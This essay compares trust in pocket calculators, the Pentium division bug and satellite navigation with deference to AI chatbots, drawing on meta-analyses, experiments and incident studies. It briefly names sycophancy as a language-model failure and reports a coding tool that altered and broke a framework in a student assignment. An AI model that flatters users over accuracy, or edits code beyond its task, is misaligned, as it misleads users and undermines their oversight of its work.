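# Calculators, maps, scores and AI: whether trust in everyday tools predicts deference to AI

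## The claim that AI will be trusted the way calculators are

People act on the output of many machines without checking it. Shoppers pay the total on the till, drivers follow the route on the screen, and lenders set interest rates from a credit score. Deference means acting on or believing an output without checking it independently. It usually does no harm, because the output is usually right. Overreliance is deference to an output that is wrong. Normalization happens when deference to a tool becomes ordinary and people stop noticing it.

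Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, technologists, economists and teachers have argued over whether artificial intelligence will become an ordinary tool, often comparing it to the pocket calculator. Most of the argument concerns large language models, which developers train on text to produce likely continuations and which form the basis of today's chatbots and AI agents.

### The argument and its advocates

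In January 2023, soon after school systems in New York City and Seattle banned ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class", Business Insider reported. He called generated text a more extreme version of the same thing, with more extreme benefits. That month, Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, predicted in Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Will Be the Calculator for Writing, Top Economist Says* that the chatbot would remove routine work and free people for more creative work. Altman used the phrase "a calculator for words" in a talk in Tokyo that June, according to The Japan Times (2023). He used it again the following May at Harvard, where, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024), he mocked the old fear that mathematical education would end once nobody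 had to work out a sine by hand.

In his book *Impromptu*, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman describes how calculators entered schools. They became cheap enough for classrooms in the mid-1970s, and many parents and teachers feared that pupils would lose skills and cheat. By 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics was recommending calculators at every grade level.

The strongest version of the argument extends beyond schools. Calculators raised much the same fears that chatbots raise now, but people adapted and the fears mostly proved wrong. Hardly anyone today reworks a calculator's answer by hand, and this deference saves a great deal of time with almost no downside. Language models take over mental work as calculators did, so people will come to defer to them too, and will be right to. On this view, even a tool that makes mistakes deserves some deference if it makes them less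 often than its user does.

The argument contains a prediction (people will defer to AI) and a judgement (their deference will be harmless or useful). The prediction could be right and the judgement wrong, since people can get used to relying on a tool that does not deserve their trust. In the remarks above, Altman and Brynjolfsson were talking about classrooms and productivity, and neither told anyone to accept a chatbot's output unchecked. The technology writer Alberto Romero still objected to the comparison, though. In *Why I Don't Buy the 'ChatGPT = Calculator for Writing' Analogy* (2023), he argued that it implies that people will eventually accept ChatGPT as they accepted calculators, and that with enough repetition nobody will question it.

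So far the evidence on adaptation is mixed. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with more than 1,000 students, in which researchers from Bocconi University and OpenAI found that access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning improved students' work in complementary ways. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and better coursework does not show that students knew when to doubt the chatbot. Altman has grown more guarded. In an interview covered in Business Today's *'AI can help kids achieve more but overreliance may hurt learning'* (2026), he compared AI to search engines and recalled that teachers came to accept Google, but he acknowledged that some children use AI to avoid thinking. According to Summify's *Stanford CS153 Frontier Systems*, an automatic summary of a lecture, he also told a Stanford class that education had seen no significant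 systemic change in the three and a half years since ChatGPT's launch. If the summary is accurate, the best-known advocate of the calculator analogy doubts that schools have yet made the adjustment it depends on.

### Critics and a partial defence

The programmer Simon Willison had used the phrase as a warning two months before Altman's Tokyo talk. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, Willison (2023) argued that people were wrongly treating ChatGPT as a search engine. He wrote that language models are good at working on language, so users should paste in the facts they care about and ask for a summary or a rewrite. He advised checking the output even then, because he had caught two AI search tools inserting invented material into text that should have come entirely from their search results. Willison also recorded two objections to the phrase. Andy Baio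 pointed out that a language model, unlike a calculator, doesn't give the same answer every time. Anthony Bucci pointed out that a chatbot's uses are open-ended, while a calculator has a well-defined set of uses.

Celeste Rodriguez Louro, a linguist at the University of Western Australia, rejects the comparison in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'* (2025) for five reasons. Calculators do not hallucinate (produce false statements as if they were fact) or persuade. They did not require traumatic low-paid labour or vast new power plants. They do not undermine people's autonomy, they have no social or linguistic bias, and they keep to one narrow domain. Four of these reasons bear on whether a user should check an answer. The point about labour and power does not, though it is a serious complaint against the industry. Rodriguez Louro adds that the analogy suits the companies that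 sell these systems, because nobody demands audits of a neutral tool. That is a reason to be suspicious of those who repeat the analogy, but it does not make it false.

Eldin Milak, a lecturer at Curtin University, replied with a partial defence of the analogy in The Conversation's *Actually, AI Is a 'Word Calculator'* (2025), which ScienceAlert republished. He accepts that the analogy can hide biases and mistakes, but argues that generative AI does calculate which words go together. English speakers say "strong tea" and find "powerful tea" odd because of how often they have heard each. A language model captures such patterns on an enormous scale, without direct access to the knowledge or emotions the words describe.

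Milak's defence keeps the word "calculator" but drops most of the reason to trust one. A calculator works out the answer its user wants, such as the product of two numbers, whereas a language model works out which text is likely to follow, and likely text can be false. Developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers, which makes them more accurate, but a fluent reply still isn't guaranteed to be correct the way arithmetic is.

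### Input, transformation and output

*The calculator analogy* (2026), a paper in *Technology in Society* by the ethicists Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, divides a task done with a tool into three stages. At the input stage, a person frames the problem and decides what to enter. At the transformation stage, the tool processes the input. At the output stage, the person interprets and verifies the result.

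Their example is a restaurant bill. A calculator does only the arithmetic, adding the prices and dividing the total, while the diners must decide which numbers to add, why to divide, and whether the answer makes sense. A language model can operate at every stage of a task. For an essay, it can suggest what to ask, develop the argument, and produce a conclusion that appears to contain its own justification.

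From this Voinea and colleagues draw three differences:

- A language model's output is fluent and looks complete, whereas a bare number still needs interpretation before anyone can use it.
- The scope of automation is wider, so a student can hand the whole chain of reasoning to one tool.
- Output is uncertain even when the request is well put, which raises the cost of verification. With a calculator, correct inputs give a correct result.

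They do not dismiss the analogy. Both tools can help or harm learning depending on how teachers use them, and decades of classroom research on calculators found, on their reading, no general loss of skill. They also cite four meta-analyses that associate language models with gains in achievement, though most of the underlying studies lasted only weeks and had no follow-up. Their case against the analogy is conceptual and concerns education, where the effort is part of the purpose. An accountant who wants a correct figure has less reason to mind losing the practice, but still has to check the figure, so the problem of verification applies outside schools too. People who used calculators gave up the transformation stage and kept the other two, so the reassuring history is little evidence of what happens when people give up all three.

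### Five differences between tools

The objections so far can be sorted into five differences, which apply to any tool to which people defer.

Error structure is how often a system errs, on which inputs, how visibly, and whether its errors affect many users at once. A mistyped digit on a calculator often gives an absurd total, but a false sentence from a language model can have the same grammar and tone as a true one. Thousands of people who ask the same model the same question may also get the same mistake. Some errors reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

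Checking whether an output is right takes time, skill and access. *LLMs are not calculators* (Jackson, 2025) applies a classic idea from computer science, that some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula with N variables may mean trying 2^N combinations, while checking one proposed combination takes a single evaluation. Users don't need to defer to a language model when its answers are this easy to check, as when programmers can test code or readers can look up citations. But Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, points out that users with a deadline skip the check, and that an answer can mislead by what it leaves out, which is hard to detect. Students in his software class insisted that a programming framework lacked certain features when a web search would have found them in the public documentation.

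Scope of delegation is how much of a task a person hands over, from a single calculation to framing the whole task, doing it and judging the result. Scope affects checking, because someone who has handed over the framing may have no view of the problem to compare the answer with.

A tool is opaque when its users, the people it affects or its makers cannot see why it produced a particular output. Most people could not explain a calculator's circuits, but this has not harmed them, because engineers can. Even the makers of a large language model can only partly explain why it produced a particular sentence.

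A system has agency when it chooses intermediate steps and acts on the world without being asked for each step. The term doesn't imply consciousness. A calculator changes only its own display and memory. In one assignment, Jackson warned his students against Cursor, an AI coding tool that edits files itself. Almost 80% of them seem to have used such automated tools anyway, and Cursor altered the underlying framework and broke it. The students apparently did not notice. This is an informal observation from one class, but it shows how an AI tool can act on output that nobody has checked.

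### Deterministic, correct and predictable

Baio's point about repeatability is true, but repeatability does not make a tool correct. A deterministic tool gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same, even if that output is wrong. A calculator with a faulty chip might show 112 for 888 ÷ 8 every time, when the answer is 111. Voinea and colleagues attribute the reliability of calculators to deterministic, heavily vetted algorithms, and the vetting matters more. Determinism helps mainly because a device that passes a test will keep passing it.

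Randomness is also not the main source of a chatbot's errors. A chatbot normally picks each token (a word or part of one) at random, choosing more likely tokens more often. If a developer sets the model to always pick the most likely token, its replies become nearly repeatable, including the mistakes. Variation can help a careful user. Jackson asked the model GPT-5.1 whether adding a number to a phone book and then removing it always leaves the book as it was. The book changes if the number was already there. One run missed this case and another found it, so a user who compared the two answers would have had reason to check them.

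A tool is predictable if its user can foresee how it will behave, and especially where it will go wrong. A deterministic tool can still be unpredictable. For example, a program that generates random-looking numbers from a hidden starting value is deterministic, but its user cannot foresee any of them. A calculator's limits, such as rounding, are few and easy to learn. Willison advises users of language models to develop a sense of where the models are most likely to fail, and warns that this is much harder than it looks.

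### When a check is worth its cost

Deference can be perfectly sensible, and a little arithmetic shows when. Let e be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong output, and c the cost of the check. Without a check the expected loss is e × L. With one, only the errors that slip through do damage, so the expected cost is e × (1 − d) × L, plus c. Checking is the cheaper course if

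e × d × L > c.

Whether a tool's output is worth checking depends on how often the tool errs, even when the stakes and the quality of the check stay the same. Suppose that a mistake would cost 10,000 pounds and that a check catches nine errors in ten. The figures in this example are illustrative. If the tool errs once in a million uses, a check is worth 0.000001 × 0.9 × 10,000 pounds, or 0.9 of a penny, which doesn't justify even a minute of anyone's time. If it errs 2% of the time, a check is worth 180 pounds, which would pay for a good deal of an expert's attention.

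The quality of the check matters as much as the error rate. At the 2% rate, checking is worth only 20 pounds to a reader who skims a polished answer and catches one error in ten. The formula also assumes that a caught error causes no further loss. That assumption fits a figure on a screen better than a tool that can act on its own, which may have sent a payment before anyone looks.

The error rate e is the hardest quantity for a user to know. Most people judge it from experience, which is a poor guide when errors are uncommon or hard to see. With a 2% error rate and independent errors, the chance of 50 correct outputs in a row is 0.98^50, or about 36%. More than a third of users would therefore meet no error in their first 50 uses, and others would meet one without recognising it. Both groups could reasonably conclude that the tool was safe to leave unchecked, even though a 2% error rate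 would still justify spending 180 pounds on every check.

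## The pocket calculator

In 1974, a four-function calculator cost nearly 50 dollars in the United States and very few classrooms had one, but the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics encouraged teachers to use them that year. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) reports that within a few years the price fell and virtually every home had a calculator. Schools adopted them more slowly. In 1982, two years after the council had begun recommending calculators at every grade level, fewer than 20% of elementary teachers and fewer than 36% of high school teachers let pupils use them in mathematics lessons.

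Voinea and colleagues quote press reports from 1975 that give some of the teachers' reasons. One fear was that calculators would "make pencil-and-paper math obsolete", and another was that children would be unable to count once the batteries ran out. Reformers replied that calculators would free pupils from tedious computation and leave more time for solving problems. Both sides could point to precedents, since slide rules and logarithm tables had raised similar worries about mental arithmetic. *Monograph No. 5* (1977), a collection for teachers in the Canadian province of Alberta, gives an idea of how unsettled the subject was. It includes an editorial called "Computational Skill Is Passé", the proceedings of a symposium sponsored by the manufacturer Rockwell International, and advice on which calculator to buy.

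Curricula and examinations changed gradually. In 1977 the national survey of American pupils' attainment tried some calculator exercises on a small sample of children who had been trained to use the device. Around the same time, teachers began to write tests on which a calculator would neither help nor hinder. In 1989 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics called for calculators and computers to be available for problem solving. During the 1990s, graphing calculators spread through high schools, and textbooks began to include problems that required them. Altman's remark that schools adapted to calculators and changed their tests is fair, but the adaptation took most of two decades, and calculators were common in homes long before teachers agreed on how to handle them.

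### Whether pupils lost their arithmetic

Researchers began testing the fears almost at once. Marilyn Suydam of Ohio State University reviewed 24 studies in 1976 and found that most were poorly designed, and many had few pupils and short trials. By 1982 she had 75 studies of calculators in ordinary lessons. According to Ellington, pupils who used calculators scored as high as other pupils or higher in 79% of them. But a smaller 1982 review concluded that elementary schools should not use calculators while children learned the basics.

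A meta-analysis takes into account how big each study's difference was, which a count of studies for and against ignores. It converts every result into an effect size, typically the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.2, which researchers usually call small, puts the average pupil in the calculator group ahead of about 58% of the other group. An effect size of 0.5, which they call moderate, puts that pupil ahead of about 69%.

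*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 529 effect sizes from 79 reports. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the findings in 1986. Average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally became better at paper-and-pencil computation and problem solving. The exception was fourth grade, when children are nine or ten, where average pupils without calculators did slightly better at computation, though the calculator group still did better at problem solving.

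Ellington repeated the exercise with 307 effect sizes from 53 studies that appeared between 1984 and 2000, and published a version in 2003. Her results depend on whether pupils could use a calculator in the test:

- When they could, skills in computation and problem solving improved significantly in all grades and at all levels of ability.
- When they could not, computation still improved among weaker pupils and among average pupils in high school. For average pupils in lower grades, and for the ablest pupils in every grade, calculators neither helped nor harmed it. Problem solving improved in all grades.

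Voinea and colleagues describe the average effects across four meta-analyses, including these two, as small to moderate and largely positive. The gains were largest when teachers built lessons around the calculator and used it to explore ideas, rather than for drills or checking results. However, the new lesson materials may explain some of these gains, as Ellington cautions about earlier studies of this kind.

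This is good evidence that using calculators in lessons doesn't destroy pupils' arithmetic skills, but it has limits. Dessart supervised both dissertations and Ellington followed Hembree's method, so their findings are less independent than they appear, even though she used later studies. She had too little data to say whether pupils retained their skills over time, and no usable data on whether they could transfer them to new kinds of problem. Some more recent studies link heavier calculator use to weaker mathematics, although this may be because weaker students use calculators more often. Most importantly, the children in the main comparisons were still having ordinary mathematics lessons, so their results don't show what happens to adults who stop doing arithmetic altogether.

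Mathematics test scores also don't measure whether someone would notice a wrong answer on the display. Teachers in a 1981 review had the impression that pupils with calculators were more likely to ask whether an answer was reasonable. An experiment with university students suggests that this habit is rare.

### A calculator that gives wrong answers

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) programmed an on-screen calculator to get certain problems wrong. They ran three studies with 482 undergraduates at two American universities. Of these, 362 had the altered calculator. The other 120, a control group in the first study, had one that worked properly.

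The students believed they were helping to test a tutoring program. In the first study they worked on six arithmetic problems with no time limit, and they were free to ignore the calculator. On the third and fifth problems, the altered calculator added 15% to the correct answer and rounded the result to a whole number. A student who subtracted 1942 from 1994 saw 60 instead of 52, and one who divided 6,766 by 12 saw 648 instead of 563.83. Half the students got these problems as plain arithmetic, and the other half got them as questions about everyday life. In the everyday version, they did the subtraction to find how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994.

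LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious of an answer if they retyped the whole problem or entered the right answer after seeing the wrong one. This measure is generous, because it included students who retyped the problem and then accepted the same wrong answer. Even so, only 20 of the 94 students who used the calculator for the subtraction showed suspicion, and only 8 of the 109 who used it for the division. When the program asked for feedback at the end, 4 of 120 said they had doubted the calculator. The problems were within the students' ability, since 97.5% of the control group got the subtraction right.

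An error of 15% may be easy to miss, since sixty, for example, is an ordinary age for a grandmother. LaCour and colleagues therefore tried larger errors in pilot tests, and found that only an addition of 120% made suspicion much more common. In the second study they used that figure and added two problems on which the calculator's answer broke a basic rule of arithmetic. It gave the product of two negative numbers as negative, and it gave 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, although multiplying a positive number by a fraction below one must make it smaller. The third study was the same, except that the researchers promised to draw twelve winners of five-dollar gift cards from the top 15% of performers.

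| Students who showed suspicion, out of those who used the calculator on the problem | Study 1: 15% added | Study 2: 120% added | Study 3: 120% added, with prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting one year from another | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7, with the sign reversed | not asked | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
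| 0.5 × 0.9, shown as 3.45 | not asked | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| Said afterwards that they had been suspicious (out of all students with the altered calculator) | 4 of 120 (3%) | 47 of 120 (39%) | 54 of 122 (44%) |

Most students missed an error in the division problem even when the calculator's answer was more than double the true one (in the second study, about 1,240 instead of about 564). The size of an error alone did little to expose it. LaCour and colleagues compared the studies and found that the rise in suspicion came mainly from students who had the everyday versions of the problems. People can spot an impossible age because they know how old grandmothers can be, but they have nothing to compare a bare quotient with. These results suggest that the common claim that a calculator's mistakes are obviously absurd is true only for users who already have a rough idea of the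 answer. Earlier research had found that students almost never make such an estimate before they calculate.

Prizes made no significant difference to suspicion. Students in the third study scored higher on a separate test of numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers), which suggests that they were trying harder, though a small chance of winning five dollars is a weak incentive. In all three studies, more numerate students were more likely to notice that something was wrong. In the first study, LaCour and colleagues delayed each answer by four seconds, hoping that students would make their own estimate, but the delay had no effect.

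Students who became suspicious of one answer did not use the calculator measurably less on later problems. The more numerate students used it about as often as the rest, and only three people across the studies never used it.

The experiment has limits. The students lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, and each saw at most four altered problems. They had also grown up with calculators that were practically always right, so checking one would rarely have been worth the effort. It would be unfair to call them careless for not expecting that a psychologist had tampered with this one.

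But this defence of the students also explains why trusting calculators has been safe. In the first study, they showed suspicion in 28 of the 203 cases (14%) in which they used the calculator on an altered problem. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary users catch the same share of a real calculator's errors, and that it errs once in a million uses. They would then accept 0.86 wrong answers per million uses. If the calculator erred in 2% of uses, the same people with the same habits would accept about 17,200.

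People rarely check a calculator's answers, so relying on one has been safe only because calculators make few errors. Fifty years of mostly harmless trust in them therefore gives little reason to expect that people will protect themselves from a tool that is wrong more often. Researchers have since tested this directly with a chatbot.

### Errors that belong to the user

In ordinary life, calculation errors usually happen because the user pressed a wrong key or chose a wrong operation. In their second study, LaCour and colleagues included one problem on which the calculator worked normally, asking students to simplify −5.25². By the usual convention, the square applies only to the number and not to the minus sign, so the answer is −27.5625. Seven of 120 students got it right. Most used the calculator to square 5.25 correctly, then gave a positive answer because they believed the two minus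 signs cancelled out.

This sort of mistake matters in hospitals, where nurses calculate doses. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* (Stake-Nilsson, Almstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed three studies of students who took dosage tests with or without a calculator. In a 1989 study of 166 students, those with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones (setting the problem up wrongly). A 2017 study of 78 students found slightly better overall results with a calculator, with borderline statistical significance, but no improvement on conceptual problems. The third study, of 85 students, found no significant difference.

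A person using a calculator still has to set up the problem and judge the result, and the remaining mistakes occur at these stages. In an invented example, a patient needs 250 milligrams of a drug, and the bottle contains 500 milligrams in every 10 millilitres. The right volume is 250 ÷ 500 × 10, or 5 millilitres. A student who swaps the first two numbers gets 20 millilitres, four times the dose, and a calculator will work out that sum just as accurately.

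### The Pentium division bug

Occasionally the device itself is wrong. In 1994 Intel's Pentium, a processor for personal computers, turned out to get some divisions wrong. Though not a pocket calculator, it did the same job in spreadsheets and in the calculator program that came with Microsoft Windows.

The chip divided in a way similar to long division by hand, using a table to estimate the next part of the answer at each step. Nicely (2011), the mathematician who made the bug public, explains in *Pentium FDIV flaw* that five cells of this table were blank by mistake. Most divisions never reached those cells, but those that did gave the same slightly wrong answer every time they were repeated.

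An engineer named Tim Coe discovered the worst known case, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. The correct answer begins 1.33382, but a flawed Pentium gave 1.33374, an error of about 0.006%. Multiplying the quotient by 3,145,727 should return 4,195,835, but on a flawed chip the result was 256 too low.

Thomas Nicely, who taught at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was using several computers to count prime numbers and add up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. He was not looking for a fault in the chip, but he checked his work as he went by recalculating some published values and by working out the reciprocals with two different methods. On 13 June 1994 his count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published figure.

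He spent the summer searching his own program for the mistake. He found a bug in the software that translated his code into machine instructions, and for a while he thought this was the cause. After he corrected for it and started again, a second discrepancy appeared on 4 October, this time between the results from a Pentium and those from an older Intel processor, the 486. He repeatedly narrowed the range of numbers until he traced the discrepancy to a single division, 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441.

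Nicely then ruled out the other explanations. A colleague's new Pentium, with a circuit board from a different manufacturer, gave the same wrong answer, and so did a different programming language and a spreadsheet. The error disappeared when he switched off the part of the chip that handles decimals. A 486 with the same type of internal connection as the Pentium divided correctly. On 22 October he got the wrong answer again on a third Pentium, on display in a Staples office supply store.

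According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Intel's own tests had already revealed the fault in May, but the company considered it trivial and quietly corrected the design of later chips. When Nicely called technical support on 24 October, the staff had no explanation to give him. Six days later he emailed a dozen or so writers and magazines who were likely to have access to other Pentiums and asked them to run the division. One of them forwarded the email, and by 2 November a software company had found the fault on some of its own machines. *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*, an account by the software firm MathWorks, reprints a 1995 article describing how the story spread over the Internet and reached front pages around the world on Thanksgiving Day.

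### How much the bug mattered

Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in 8.77 billion random divisions, and that an average user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. That works out to roughly 900 divisions a day. Nicely's count of the affected pairs of numbers gives a similar rate, about one in 7.6 billion. IBM, which also made chips, disputed the assumption that people divide random numbers. It argued that spreadsheet values are more likely to have the patterns that trigger the fault, so errors would be thousands or even millions of times more common in practice. Nicely thought that IBM's estimate was seriously exaggerated and that Intel's was realistic, if a little optimistic.

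The dispute shows that an average error rate can leave out who is affected and whether a second computer would catch the error. The fault depended only on the numbers, so a spreadsheet containing an affected pair gave a wrong answer on every recalculation, while people whose work never involved such a pair were safe. All the flawed chips also shared the same errors, so a colleague with the same computer would have confirmed the wrong figure.

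In support of his view, Nicely pointed out that roughly a million people had used Pentiums for more than a year without noticing the error. He wrote that either it was harmless to almost all of them or almost all of them were extremely sloppy. LaCour and colleagues' results make it hard to tell which, because if students overlook an error of 15%, nobody should expect office workers to spot one of 0.006%. Nicely's better evidence was that his workplace kept two computers with flawed chips in public use for five years and offered a reward to anyone who could show an error that the flaw had caused in real work, and nobody claimed it. He was probably right that the bug made little difference to the average user, but he still recommended that people run life-critical calculations on two different systems.

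### A test that anyone could repeat

The bug was corrected in public because it was deterministic. Nicely could change one thing at a time, from the circuit board to the programming language, and see whether the error remained. Strangers could check his claim by typing in one division, whatever Intel said about it. A company could far more easily have dismissed an intermittent fault as a customer's mistake.

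Because the error was repeatable, software could also work around it. Intel recommended that programmers replace each division with a short routine that checked the divisor for patterns that could trigger the error. If it found one, the routine multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, which left the quotient unchanged but moved the calculation away from the blank cells. The routine slowed a computer by perhaps 20% and protected only programs whose makers issued a new version. On 20 December 1994 Intel offered to replace all the flawed chips, and in January it announced a charge of 475 million dollars. Nicely ran billions of divisions with the error-triggering patterns on his replacement chips and found no errors.

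A user cannot check a deterministic machine by repeating a calculation on it. A flawed Pentium made the same mistake every time, and LaCour and colleagues' calculator gave students the same wrong answer however often they retyped the problem. The Pentium bug came to light through comparison with something that did not share the fault: a published figure, a different processor, or a multiplication to undo the division. For more than a year, repeatability did nothing to bring the error to users' attention, though it made the error easy to prove once someone had found it.

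Nicely kept comparing results from different computers. By 2011 he had found more than fifty additional errors, which he attributed to defective memory chips, faulty disks and possibly the operating system. Some were temporary memory faults that would not have recurred on a second run. In several cases he had no reason to doubt the result until another computer produced a different one.

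## Satellite navigation

A satellite navigation system calculates about as reliably as a pocket calculator, but it relies on a map that can be wrong. Unlike the students with the altered calculator, drivers can often spot a mistake by looking at the road.

### How the system produces a route

Satellites broadcast radio signals that carry the exact time. The receiver in a car or phone uses each signal's delay to work out its distance from that satellite, and with four satellites it can find its position, usually to within a few metres. The software then moves this position onto the nearest road, a step called map matching, because cars are usually on roads.

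The map stores each road as a line with attributes such as the speed limit, surface, width and headroom under bridges. To choose a route, the software assigns every stretch of road a number, often the expected driving time, and searches for the route with the lowest total. Standard search methods always find the lowest total for the numbers they are given. The software then turns the route into spoken instructions and arrows on a screen.

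Suppose a driver can get home by a 3-kilometre road at 45 km/h, which takes four minutes, or by an 8-kilometre detour at 60 km/h, which takes eight. The bridge on the short road has collapsed, but the map still shows it as open. Given that map, the navigation system's route search correctly picks the short road every time. A better search method or a more accurate position would not help. Once somebody deletes the bridge from the map, the same search picks the detour.

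A different processor exposed the Pentium's error, but a second navigation app might not reveal that a bridge is missing, since it could be using the same map data as the first. Drivers can check the map reliably by comparing it with the road itself.

### 158 incidents in the news

In *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) made the first systematic study of serious incidents involving navigation devices. They searched a news database for English-language stories published since 2010, then discarded opinion columns and duplicate reports. That left 158 incidents, in which 52 people died, two of them children. More than half of the incidents involved neither death nor serious injury. In one incident, a group of skiers set out for the Alpine resort of La Plagne and ended up in Plagne, a town 715 kilometres away.

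Of the incidents, 90 were crashes, 25 were long detours, and 31 left people stuck, often in remote country. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges accounted for 42% of the crashes, compared with less than 2% in a representative sample of crashes reported by American police. If the devices had merely happened to be in cars that crashed anyway, the two sets of crashes should look more alike. Some of the gap may still come from journalists' choices, since a lorry wedged under a bridge is more newsworthy than a minor collision.

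Two researchers with training in geography and computer science read each story and recorded what had gone wrong with the technology. They could assign a cause to 120 incidents.

| Technical cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong road attributes | 64 |
| Unclear or misleading instructions | 18 |
| Unsuitable or unexplained choice of route | 18 |
| Confusion between places with similar names | 8 |
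| Place name or address matched to the wrong coordinates | 7 |
| Missing or wrong roads or other map features | 5 |

Road attributes were involved in 53% of the incidents with a known technical cause. In 30 cases the problem was a physical feature such as the surface or width of the road, and in 17 it was the headroom under a bridge. The map usually showed the road but not the details that made the road unsuitable for that vehicle. Lin and colleagues suggest that map companies may be adding roads faster than they add these details.

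Inaccurate positioning, a common annoyance in everyday use, did not appear among the causes. Map matching probably contributed to a few incidents, including three in which people drove along a railway line beside a road. The software had likely placed the car on the road, so the driver saw no sign of trouble on the screen.

The study can't give a rate of harm per journey because it has neither the number of harmful incidents nor the number of journeys. Nobody knows what share of incidents reaches the press. Newspapers may favour fatal accidents, while some deaths leave no witness or evidence to connect them with a device. 97% of the stories also came from just five English-speaking countries. The corpus shows how these failures happen, but not whether a driver would have been safer with a paper map.

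### A collapsed bridge in North Carolina

On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was following Google Maps directions home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina. His Jeep went off a collapsed bridge into Snow Creek and he drowned, according to his family's lawsuit, as reported by the Associated Press (Schoenbaum, 2023). It was late at night, and the family says the bridge had no warning signs or barricades (*Family Sues Google for Father's Death*, McGraw Hill, 2023).

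The family says that the bridge collapsed in 2013 and that Google Maps kept directing drivers across it. In September 2020 another resident reported the danger through the app's "suggest an edit" feature. Schoenbaum describes a November 2020 email in which Google confirmed it had received her report and was reviewing it. The family alleges that the company did nothing more, and that the app still showed the road as passable in April 2023, six months after Paxson's death. They also argue that Google should have known from its own traffic data that nobody was crossing the bridge.

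Paxson's widow filed the suit in Wake County Superior Court on 19 September 2023. *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners*, a press release by the family's lawyers, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky (2023), describes it as a negligence claim against defendants including Google and the owners of the private road. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. No judgment or settlement appears to have been reported, so the account of Google's inaction is still an allegation. In North Carolina, a driver's own carelessness can defeat a negligence claim even if the defendant was also careless, so the court may have to decide whether Paxson should have seen the gap.

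If the allegations are true, the route search worked and the map was wrong, as in the example of the two roads. Anyone could confirm the error by looking at the bridge, but only Google could correct its map. An error at one minor bridge affects only the few drivers whose route crosses it, and a company that maps millions of roads can overlook it for years.

### Why drivers follow a bad instruction

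In many cases where drivers followed satellite navigation into a lake or along a railway, the view was less clear than it sounds. In the two cases described here, the instruction was also too simple for the junction. One driver reached a motorway ramp directly beside a railway line at night and was instructed to turn right. He turned onto the tracks, and ten kilometres later he jumped out before a train destroyed the car. Another driver, instructed to take the first left at a roundabout, took the first opening she came to. It was a motorway exit, and she died driving against the traffic.

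A road that looks wrong can still be a good route, so drivers may not recognize a navigation error. One British family followed their device onto an unsealed road in the Australian outback because they thought it was a shortcut, and they were stuck in the mud for four days. A woman who drove into a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay."

A hypothetical example shows why her unfamiliarity mattered. Suppose that one instruction in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and that dangerous instructions always look strange to the driver. About 200 of the good instructions also look strange to a visitor, because every road is new, so a strange instruction has only a 1 in 201 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.5%. A local driver might find only two of the good instructions strange, so the chance would be 1 in 3. Local knowledge protects people because it makes their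 surprise a better sign that something is wrong. The students' knowledge of how old grandmothers can be works in the same way.

The visitor is therefore usually right to assume that an odd route is a good one. Slowing down to look still makes sense, because it takes a few seconds and the possible harm is enormous. But drivers can only do this if they are watching the road, and 21 of the fatal incidents involved distraction. In five of those, the driver was using a feature that had little to do with the route, such as zooming in on the map.

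Lin and colleagues could tell whether the driver was local in 63% of incidents, and 78% of those involved someone from outside the area. This does not prove that each journey is riskier for a visitor, because the remaining cases are unknown and people probably use navigation more when they are away from home. Drivers can also be unfamiliar with places near home. Paxson lived about four miles from the party but, according to his family, had never been to that house.

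Drivers notice most navigation errors quickly, when they reach a closed road or can't find a turn, and they lose only a few minutes. This makes it reasonable to rely on a device that is wrong far more often than a calculator. Someone who takes a false date from a chatbot, however, may see nothing afterwards that contradicts it.

However, feedback from the road can come too late, as it did at Snow Creek. It can also build up so gradually that no single moment seems alarming, which may be how a Belgian woman who set out for a nearby railway station ended up in Croatia. Some errors are never noticed, because a route that takes ten minutes longer than necessary still reaches the destination, and the driver has no reason to trust the device any less.

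### Spatial memory

Another worry is that people who follow instructions will lose the ability to find their own way. The best-known evidence is *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020). The researchers asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, how many hours they had used GPS in their lives, then tested them in two virtual mazes without GPS. Participants could solve the mazes by learning where things lay in relation to landmarks, which the researchers call a spatial memory strategy, or by memorising turns, which is closer to following a device.

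People with more GPS experience relied less on spatial memory, noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps, but the links were weak. The correlation with map drawing was −0.22, so GPS experience accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores. Lifetime GPS use was significantly related to 5 of the 11 measures.

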